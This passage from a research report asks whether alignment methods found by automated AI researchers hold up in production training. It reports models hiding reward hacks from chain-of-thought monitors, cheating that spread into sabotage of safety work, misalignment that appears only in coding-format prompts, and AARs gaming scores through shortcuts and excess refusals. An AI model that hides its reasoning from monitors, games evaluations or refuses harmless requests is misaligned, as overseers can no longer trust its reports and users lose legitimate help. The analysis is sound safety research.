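A method found by an AAR could fail in production training even if the production model were the same size as the model the AAR used. The production model usually starts with fewer faults and goes through more training after the fix. It also has to stay helpful, capable and affordable to train. Training can also change the model so that a test score no longer tracks the behaviour it is used to measure.

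### A stronger starting point

Suppose a method eliminates half of a model's failures. If the model fails on 40% of test questions, the method raises its score by 20 percentage points. If the model fails on only 2%, the score rises by 1 point. The August study of ten alignment faults measured the share of the headroom closed, which would be 50% in both of these examples.

The smaller gain is also much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gain, researchers need to test each version of the model on about 80 questions. For the 1-point gain they need about 2,300, more than ten times as many as an average benchmark in that study contains.

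Chen and colleagues deliberately worked near the 40% end of this range by choosing small models with plenty of room to improve. Their gains in points are therefore probably close to the largest these methods can produce.

In production, a method may not fix even half of the failures that remain after existing training. Suppose a small model fails on 40 questions in 100, and 38 of those failures are easy to fix. A method fixes 20 of the 40, all of them easy ones. If the company's existing training already fixes all 38 easy failures, the method adds nothing.

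The trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't show whether adding a dataset built by an AI agent to Anthropic's full alignment training would help. The dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, and the full training closed 72%. Together they would close about 90% if the dataset fixed 65% of what the full training missed, but still 72% if it fixed only failures that the full training already fixes. Chen and colleagues don't report a run that combined them.

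Production models can have large gaps in their training, and filling one can improve their behaviour a lot. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one such gap at Anthropic. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, without tools. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in tests where it worked as an agent and was tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

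An experiment at OpenAI comes closer to measuring what a method adds to a realistic training recipe. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute. They trained one on OpenAI's standard mix of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not built for this purpose, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points.

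The gain was smaller on realistic inputs, averaging 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used data from real production traffic. That implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The paper doesn't explain the difference. People designed this method, so the result is evidence that a method can improve on a realistic baseline, but not that methods found by AARs usually do.

### Training that comes afterwards

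In production, reinforcement learning on other tasks would often follow the fix, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains survive it. Such training can bring a fault back without rewarding it directly. Suppose a model's flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and its other answers earn 0.5, perhaps because the flattering ones also tend to be longer and more thorough. In a simplified version of the training, each round multiplies the probability of an answer in proportion to its reward. If p is the share of flattering answers, r₁ their average reward, r₀ the average reward of the others and r̄ the overall average, then one round changes p by

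Δp = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / r̄

When p is 20%, the first round adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.52, or about 3 percentage points. The table compares this model with one in which a method first cut flattery to 2%.

| Rounds of later training | Flattery without the method | Flattery with the method | Reduction due to the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| 10 | 61% | 11% | 50 points |
| 20 | 91% | 44% | 47 points |
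| 40 | 99.7% | 97% | 3 points |

The benefit of the fix grows at first because the fault spreads quickly in the untreated model, but later the benefit nearly disappears. Researchers could not predict either change from a test run right after the fix.

The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In its simulations, a trait that the reward never targeted still spread if it was correlated with something the reward did target. A trait that was absent from every available answer couldn't spread, so removing a fault completely may protect a model far better than making it rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework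 for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

One defence is replay, which mixes examples from the earlier training into the later training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested it on small simulated learners. The learners first learned from people not to break a rule, then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Without replay, they ended up breaking the rule at least 99.9% of the time. With full replay, one type of learner broke it about 12% of the time and another almost never.

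Results conflict on whether training language models to reason makes them less safe. *ThinkSafe* (2026) cites earlier findings that such training can weaken a model's safeguards, and that restoring them can reduce its reasoning ability. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five benchmarks.

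Part of the disagreement may come from researchers testing models in different situations. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), Qwen and Llama models that had learned to use a search tool still deflected harmful requests by searching for something harmless. But when the researchers made them start a search before they could refuse, the safety of their queries was up to 68.6% lower than in the original models. An ordinary test of refusals would have missed this. Adding a training penalty for internal activity associated with harmful searches restored the original level of safety without lowering accuracy.

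Later training can also create new faults. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed this in 2025 with Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, the model first read documents about ways to cheat on graded tasks, then trained in environments where cheating was possible. At about the same point that it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. It is not clear that an earlier fix for sycophancy would have prevented any of this.

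Applying the fix last may hide a fault in some contexts and leave it in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this when they gave their model further training on human preferences. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterwards, the model looked almost normal on standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as if they were code, harmful answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total.

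The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples in one training set, which could happen by accident in production. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22% of the same questions in the coding format. An AAR that scored its methods only on the standard questions would find nothing left to fix.

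There is good evidence that some alignment gains persist. Kutasov and colleagues improved the alignment of Claude models by training them on documents about the principles Anthropic wants them to follow, stories about AIs behaving well, and better examples of good answers. The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, alignment also improved in the comparison run without these changes, so the later training wasn't working against the gains.

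Jagadeesh and colleagues applied more pressure by training models to give bad medical advice. Scores on three general alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10 in the model that had trained on beneficial traits and by 0.36 in the comparison model. But the comparison model hadn't been through any reinforcement learning, so the other model's smaller drop may be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than the beneficial traits.

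People designed the methods in both experiments and aimed them at a model's broad character or principles. Most of the August methods, by contrast, are short fixes for one fault, and apparently no one has published a test of whether they last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, a July 2026 paper on supervised fine-tuning, also lists survival through later reinforcement learning as an open question.

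### Costs that the score leaves out

The easiest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse more. When AARs spent a week searching on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.02, but the researchers' checks rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.61. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. In a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the four highest-scoring methods all made the model refuse too much and damaged its arithmetic.

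Capability checks like this one detect only large losses in the abilities they test. In the ten main runs, Chen and colleagues tested each model on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if its confidence interval on one of these tests was entirely below the original model's. The instruction test had only 200 prompts, so a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points on it before being rejected.

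Instruction-following fell in all ten runs. For five of the faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop could be noise on its own, but if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is somewhat higher because several faults share a target model, and therefore a single measurement of the starting score, but the methods very probably made the models worse at following instructions. A company would notice a drop of that size in a product, and applying ten such fixes together might cause a larger one.

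Jagadeesh and colleagues found a smaller drawback. Their method raised refusals in everyday chat from 1.5% to 2.7%, or about 12,000 more per million conversations. These refusals don't explain most of the alignment gains, because the new model still did better than the comparison model on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only questions that both had answered. Better alignment also doesn't always make a model less capable, since the new model matched or beat the comparison model on every capability test and scored 7.1 points higher in software engineering.

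The proxy task also leaves out the cost of running a method at full scale. Shi and colleagues, whose agents trained a 30-billion-parameter model, give an order-of-magnitude estimate that a training run at that size costs roughly 1,000 times as much as one on a model of about 124 million parameters. An agent can repeat a run several times on a small model to average out the noise, but each repeat on a large model is long and expensive.

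Some methods would also need changes to a company's training system. The April method that recovered 0.93 of the performance gap adds a stage to ordinary training. Wen and colleagues say this stage makes random changes to the model's parameters and moves them towards the changes that make its judgements more confident and consistent. Many of the August methods use activation steering, which adds or removes a pattern in the model's internal activity. Both techniques are easy to run in a short program on one processor, but engineers may have to build and test new code to use them in a system that splits a model across thousands of processors.

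The half-hour limit affects which methods AARs find. Chen and colleagues report that AARs rarely proposed reinforcement learning because it takes too long on one processor. Companies use reinforcement learning heavily, so the AARs mostly passed over one of the main parts of production training where a fix might go.

### When the score stops measuring the behaviour

A method can also change how well a score tracks the behaviour. In October 2026, Google gave an example unrelated to automated research. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies can read that reasoning to look for reward hacking. In one small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for hacking had accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

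Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

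If the hack-like features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), but anyone who measured hacking by what the model wrote would have concluded that the penalty was working well. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the post that accompanied the report, gives the penalised run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

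An AAR could easily make the same mistake. If its score counts how often a model mentions cheating, a method that teaches the model to keep quiet about cheating will rank higher. That method could also undermine a company's monitoring of its released models, which may rely on the same written reasoning. A proxy task that scores only final answers would not detect this. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this problem and found that their training hadn't made the model's reasoning any less useful for monitoring.

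Something similar happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on situations much like those in Anthropic's blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. They warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

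### Building the missing parts into the proxy task

Researchers can add many of these things to the proxy task. They could start from a model that has already had standard alignment training, follow each fix with some reinforcement learning, and check for refusals and lost abilities. But each addition makes the search slower or less sensitive.

A stronger starting model fails less often, so the tests need many more questions. If two hours of reinforcement learning follow every half-hour fix, each attempt takes five times as long, and the 75 processor-hours that covered 150 methods cover only 30. Researchers could instead give the extra training only to the ten leading methods for a fault, which would add 20 processor-hours to the original search. This would catch fixes that wear off quickly, but the AARs couldn't learn from the results while they searched, and two hours on a small model may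 be a poor substitute for weeks on a large one.

Adding more checks also means rejecting more harmless methods by mistake. If ten independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of harmless methods, together they reject about 40% of them. Looser checks would reject fewer, but they would also miss more real damage.

A search also tends to select methods that do about as much damage as the checks allow. In the 32-billion-parameter run, a judge rated unnecessary refusals from 1 to 10, with 1 the best. The limit was 1.024, and the best accepted method was rated 1.047, which passed only because its confidence interval just touched the limit. The winner in the 72-billion-parameter run passed by 0.001. A company therefore learns much less from such a check when the method that passes won a long search than when it was chosen for other reasons.

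The Opus 4.8 trial suggests how more realistic conditions restrict the search for methods. The researchers started from a stronger model and rejected methods that increased unnecessary refusals or made the model more aware that it was being tested. The agent tried only about a third as many candidates as the AARs usually tried for one fault in the main study, and it could change only the data, which limited the resources each attempt needed. In the sycophancy search on a small model, most of the gain had come from changing the training objective. Adding one term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a reference version had raised the best score from 4.5% to 18.7% of the headroom.

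## What does research on distribution shift say about gains that pass held-out tests?

Even a proxy task with realistic training stages and checks for side effects relies on held-out tests. A good score on a held-out test is strong evidence that a method will work on more examples from the same source, but weaker evidence that it will work in production training, where the data, the model and the rest of the training recipe are different. Machine-learning researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how distribution shift affects scores, mostly with image classifiers and tabular census data. Their work shows how a method can pass a properly run held-out test and fail later, though not how often alignment methods will transfer.

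### Two kinds of shift

Let X be the input and Y the correct label. In an X-shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In a Y|X-shift, that relation changes, so the same input can have a different correct label.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of distribution shift in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using a program that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Training the program mostly on Californians aged 25 or under and using it mostly on older Californians produces an X-shift. Training it in California and using it in Puerto Rico produces a Y|X-shift, because two people with the same job and education can earn different amounts in the two places.

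Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases, 11.2 points for age and 10.3 for Puerto Rico. But when the team compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, accuracy on the original data explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on older Californians and only 19% in Puerto Rico. Choosing the program with the highest accuracy on the original data would therefore have worked reasonably well for older Californians, but not much better than choosing at random for Puerto Rico.

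A Y|X-shift is harder to handle than an X-shift because more data of the original kind may not help. A single model can in principle be right everywhere under an X-shift. But when identical inputs have different labels in California and Puerto Rico, as can happen under a Y|X-shift, a model that is right in California must be wrong in Puerto Rico. Fixing this requires collecting labels from the new setting or finding the missing variable, such as local wages.

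Liu and colleagues attribute at least 80% of the accuracy drops larger than 8 points mainly to Y|X-shifts, which are changes in how the label depends on the input. They expect such shifts to be less common in vision and language, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to choose the label. Alignment may be a partial exception, because two companies can want different replies to the same request for medical advice, and the request doesn't include which company's policy applies. A method tuned on one company's preferences would therefore be subject to a Y|X-shift if it were used at the other.

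### Scores that fall while rankings hold

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main test of image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new images than on the original test set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points.

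| Classifier | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (the best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Newer classifiers kept their lead over older ones, though. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original test and by 28.2 on the new one. If years of reusing the original test had caused the drop, the newer classifiers should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost to their original levels.

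This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a method transfers, because both scores can fall without changing the effect τ. Rankings are less reliable when scores are close, as they largely are at the top of an AAR's leaderboard. PNASNet came third on the new test, and the classifier that had been fourth on the original test, 0.4 points behind PNASNet, came first.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern much more widely, in over 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For 219 ImageNet models, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). When the new data were satellite photographs from later years, R² was 0.984. Longer training, more data or different settings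 moved a model along the line but not off it. If all shifts were like this, an AAR that raised its held-out score could expect a gain on other data too.

### Where the line breaks

One of the exceptions in Miller and colleagues' study is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model has to find tumours. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

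Higher accuracy on familiar data can also go with lower accuracy on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. They also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets. They think earlier studies missed the pattern because those studies compared different kinds of network after a fixed amount of training. The pattern disappeared when they plotted their own results that way.

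Averaging over a whole test set hides more cases in which models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied models that read chest X-rays. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data were also more accurate on 71,433 images from a new hospital system (a correlation of 0.86). But on a subset of 55,000 of those images, the correlation was −0.60. The team used an algorithm to search for such a subset, which would normally make the result suspect. However, they tested it on models that the search had not used, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The size of these subsets varies a lot between datasets. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest was only 6% of the images.

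Noisy labels make a reversal more likely. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. Weak-to-strong supervision involves label noise by design, since the teacher's labels are often wrong.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

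D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The data and the objective don't determine which of these models training produces, and the random seed may determine it instead.

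Teney and colleagues cite an example with BERT, an early language model. Copies trained with different seeds scored about the same on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores on HANS differed widely. HANS contains pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge". A copy that relies on shared words does well on MNLI but badly on HANS.

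The same thing could easily happen with a fix for sycophancy. One model might learn to check the user's claim, and another to disagree with anyone who sounds confident. If every confident user in the test is wrong, both models get full marks, and adding more questions of the same kind won't tell them apart. The test would also need questions in which the confident user is right. The best deception method in the August study included a similar safeguard by training the model on true statements as well as false ones.

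Teney and colleagues distinguish underspecification from misspecification, in which the objective favours the wrong model. Suppose the answer key wrongly marks disagreement as correct on 5% of the test questions. The model that always disagrees now scores 100%, and the model that checks claims scores 95%. With underspecification, a researcher can pick the better model without giving up any of the score. Here the better model scores lower, so an AAR that ranks methods by score will never pick it.

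### Models that generalise and methods that generalise

Most of this work measures whether a trained model keeps its accuracy on new data. An AAR's method needs a different test, which is whether its gain over the baseline persists. The model's drop in accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose the baseline scores 70% on familiar data and a model trained with the method scores 80%. If they score 60% and 70% on new data, the model has lost ten points but the method's gain is unchanged. If they both score 78%, the model has lost only two points but no longer does better than the baseline.

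The April study used both kinds of test. One put out-of-distribution questions to students that the AARs had already trained, and the other reran two of the methods on new mathematics and code data. Only the reruns are direct evidence about the methods.

The closest precedent for testing many methods this way comes from domain generalisation, which tries to train models on several kinds of data (such as photographs, paintings and cartoons) so that they work on an unseen kind, such as sketches. By 2020 the field had produced dozens of methods, each with a paper reporting an improvement. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed called DomainBed and ran 14 algorithms on seven datasets, including a plain baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training data and minimises the average error. Every algorithm used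 the same network and image processing, and was tuned over 20 random settings for each test. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices.

No algorithm beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Carefully tuned ERM also matched the best published results, averaging 81.9% against 81.6%, even though the comparison used the strongest competitor for each dataset.

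Choosing ERM's settings with some data from the target domain raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, more than any of the new algorithms did. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a small amount of validation data from the target domain helped a lot, and more than better training methods did without it.

The published gains may still have been real despite DomainBed's results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that their ERM used a larger network than some of the earlier papers did, and that better implementations might help some of the competing methods. Many of these methods reduce to ERM when their extra term is set to zero, so tuning tends to make the results more similar.

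*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers another explanation. It audits the leading datasets and finds that most of them never change the misleading cues that the methods were supposed to ignore. If a cue still predicts the right answer in the new domain, a model that uses it should outscore one that ignores it. On this reading, the methods may have worked as intended, but the benchmarks couldn't detect it. Both explanations could be true, and DomainBed's averages alone can't show how much each contributes.

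A recent successor had more mixed results. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods for combining inputs such as video and sound. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, but their results are slightly more favourable than that. Three of the eight methods had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten main comparisons with several training domains, and one of them, MOOSA, was ahead by 1 to 8 points.

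The rankings were much less stable. MBCD was the best method for recognising actions from video and sound in one set of kitchens, 5 points ahead of ERM, so someone who had tested only on those videos would have recommended it. But it came last of the nine methods at diagnosing motor faults and was 3 points behind ERM at judging sentiment.

Apparently no one has published a comparison of this breadth for the methods that companies use to align language models. The tests of transformer modifications by Narang and Zhao and their colleagues are similar, but they concern network design. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) is closer because it provides a common setup for comparing alignment algorithms. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model on preference data built either from a collection of chat prompts called lmsys or from synthetic prompts. The lmsys prompts gave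 better results on held-out lmsys prompts. The researchers warn that existing benchmarks might obscure such differences, so a comparison of alignment methods would need carefully chosen tests as well as equal tuning.

### Shortcuts that pass out-of-distribution tests

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has no lasting connection with it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which learns to label animals on grass as cows. New photographs of cows from another country won't reveal the mistake if those cows are on grass too.

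*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates the effect with artificial data in which shape predicts the label about 85% of the time and the researchers can make colour predict it better. When colour matched the label in 98% of training examples, a model trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99% accuracy on those examples. When the researchers reversed the colours, its accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

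The table works out what two simple rules would score on different tests of this kind.

| Share of test examples where colour matches the label | Rule that follows colour | Rule that follows shape |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 2% | 2% | 85% |

The test in the second row is out of distribution, since colour is less reliable there than in training, but it still ranks the shortcut first. The ranking reverses only when colour becomes less reliable than shape. A test therefore has to break the pattern that the method may be using, not merely differ from training.

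Adding more varied data doesn't help if all of it shares the same shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports experiments on coloured digits in which standard algorithms did well when colour predicted the label in the usual way and badly when that relationship was reversed. Adding a domain in which colour predicted the label less reliably still left a large gap between typical and worst-case accuracy. Adding one in which the relationship was reversed closed most of the gap.

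In the April study, Wen and colleagues set aside out-of-distribution tests for each task, with problems from a different mathematics competition and harder programming problems. They report that high-scoring methods which exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also passed these tests.

In the code task, for example, the AAR had to judge whether programs were correct. The researchers had collected the programs from several language models, so that no single model's style would reveal the answers, and had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. But an AAR worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups were more often correct. If there were only two source models, it would label every program from model A correct and every program from model B incorrect.

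| Test | Correct programs from A | Correct programs from B | Accuracy of judging by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Harder problems | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Harder problems, balanced within each source | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Harder problems barely affect this shortcut, because it depends on who wrote the programs rather than on the content of the problems. Balancing correct and incorrect programs within each source would make it fail. The mathematics shortcut, choosing the most common answer, would also work on the new competition if that answer was usually correct there. Making it fail would require problems whose most common answer is wrong.

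Some AARs also wrote tests for the programs and ran them. This is a good way to find out whether code works, but it bypasses the weak teacher, which defeats the purpose of the experiment. The trick would work on any other set of runnable programs too, so scores on them would not expose it, and someone has to read the method to catch it.

By the same standard, the August study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection was probably more informative than the one for privacy, because it used a new format. The privacy one came from a familiar benchmark and so shared more of that benchmark's patterns.

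A test for reliance on a shortcut also needs enough examples where the shortcut fails. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined ways to correct image classifiers that use shortcuts. In most of its datasets, each group of examples that went against the shortcut had only two validation images. Validation scores were far too high and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. A model that guesses has a one in four chance of getting two yes-or-no examples right, so among ten such models there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right.

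Researchers first have to know which pattern to break. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a two-step way to find such patterns in text classifiers, which lists the features that correlate with a label in the training data and then checks which of them the classifier relies on. AARs' methods are easier to inspect in one respect, because a person can read the code and see that it groups programs by author. But reading the code won't reveal a pattern that the trained model has learned by itself.

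Benchmarks run on a small model cannot reveal whether a method depends on the model's size or on the particular recipe that produced it. A method that depends on either can pass every test, however varied the questions, because both stay the same throughout. As König and colleagues point out, checking for this requires further experiments on larger models.

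## What has been learned from social programmes that worked in trials and weakened at scale?

Few AI researchers can afford experiments on a production model. Economists and public-health researchers have more experience with the equivalent step, because governments often adopt programmes that did well in small trials, and the effects are then measured again. The effect has often been much smaller the second time, and in a few cases researchers could work out why.

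### The voltage effect

Implementation scientists, who study how health and social programmes work in ordinary use, call it the "voltage effect" when a programme's benefits shrink as it expands, because voltage drops along an electrical cable with distance from the source. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) cites work on the effect going back to 2007, and the economist John List used the term as the title of a 2022 book.

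*Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, gives five causes of programmes weakening at scale. The table pairs each cause with an example from these two works and its nearest counterpart in automated research. The economists were not writing about AI training, so the last column and the comparisons with AARs in the rest of this section are only analogies.

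| Cause | Example from a social programme | Nearest counterpart in automated research |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | D.A.R.E., a US drug-education scheme, did well in an early study in Honolulu, but later studies found that it didn't work | A method that tops the leaderboard by luck |
| Unrepresentative participants | Fortified salt reduced anaemia in trials that sought out adolescent women, but not in a broader population | Target models chosen because they have many faults |
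| Unrepresentative situation | A smart thermostat promised large energy savings, but most customers undid the energy-saving settings | A production system in place of a short research program |
| Spillovers | Higher pay led Uber drivers to work longer, but at scale they spent some of the extra hours taking passengers from each other | None between models |
| Rising costs | California cut class sizes across the state and had to hire many inexperienced teachers | A method that runs easily on one processor but needs new engineering on thousands |

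Al-Ubaydli and colleagues write the change in a programme's average benefit as

ΔV = δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃

Here δ₁ is the change due to spillovers and the quality of delivery, δ₂ corrects for participants who benefit more or less than the average person, and δ₃ corrects for error in the trial's estimate. Suppose a trial shows a gain of 10 points, of which 3 are luck and 2 come from choosing unusually responsive people. If poorer delivery removes another point, the gain at scale is 4. But any of the terms can be positive. If the programme works better when more people take part, and δ₁ is +7 instead of −1, the gain at scale is 12.

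A social programme scales up by reaching more people, so its effect at scale is an average over thousands of them, whereas an alignment method scales up by moving to one larger model with a longer training process. A method that helps most models could still fail on the one the company needs it for.

### Small trials and selective publication

The largest comparison of research with government practice concerns nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing the financial incentives much. A typical nudge is a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with nudges from two teams that design and test them for US government agencies.

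The journal sample had 26 trials and about 500,000 participants. The government sample had 126 trials, including unpublished ones, and over 23 million participants. Each trial measured take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as rejoining a savings plan. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

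Much of this gap comes from the size of the trials. In the 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that the median nudge in the journals had 484 people in its treatment group. A trial of that size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. That implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so a result had to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge's true effect was 1.4 points, any trial of that size with a significant positive result overstated it at least threefold. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published.

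The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In the 2020 version, selective publication could explain the whole gap. By the later estimate, about 5 of the 7.3 missing percentage points don't reflect any real loss of effect. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges themselves. For instance, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. Since the two groups tested different nudges, the comparison can't show that any particular nudge weakened.

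Automated research has an advantage here because the AARs' system records every attempt, much as the government teams did, so failures within a search stay visible. But the winner's curse still inflates the top score, and a company could publish its successful searches and not the others. The benchmarks are also small by this standard, so a gain of a few points on any one is poor evidence.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. The median forecast for the government trials was 4 points, but among people who worked on nudges in practice it was 1.95, much closer to the actual effect. Engineers who have put many research ideas into production training might likewise predict better than readers of the published papers, and collecting their forecasts before a trial would take little effort.

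### Starting where the effect is largest

Repeating a trial doesn't help much if every repeat takes place somewhere unusually favourable. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households, of energy-saving programmes run by the company Opower. The programmes sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used the first ten trials to predict the effect in the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

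Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also started with households that used a lot of energy, so the effect fell as they extended the programme to others. Allcott had detailed data on the households in the early trials, but adjusting for their characteristics didn't remove the bias.

Suppose the reports cut energy use by 3% in environmentalist areas and 1% elsewhere. If nine of the first ten sites are in environmentalist areas, the average cut across those ten is 2.8%. If only a fifth of the later sites are, their average is 1.4%. Running 50 more trials with the early mix of sites would make researchers more confident in the 2.8% figure without bringing it closer to 1.4%.

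In the August study of ten alignment faults, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose target models with plenty of room to improve. Testing a method on another 20 open models of that kind would have the same weakness as Opower's early trials. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a similar temptation in medicine, where patients who expect to benefit most are easier and cheaper to recruit. A method's effect is likewise easier to detect in models with many faults.

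The bias should be easier to study in AI, since researchers can measure a model's starting score exactly and choose models across the whole range. They could then see whether a method's gain disappears as the starting score rises. Models could still differ in ways the score doesn't capture, such as which problems a company's earlier training has already fixed.

### The same programme under different management

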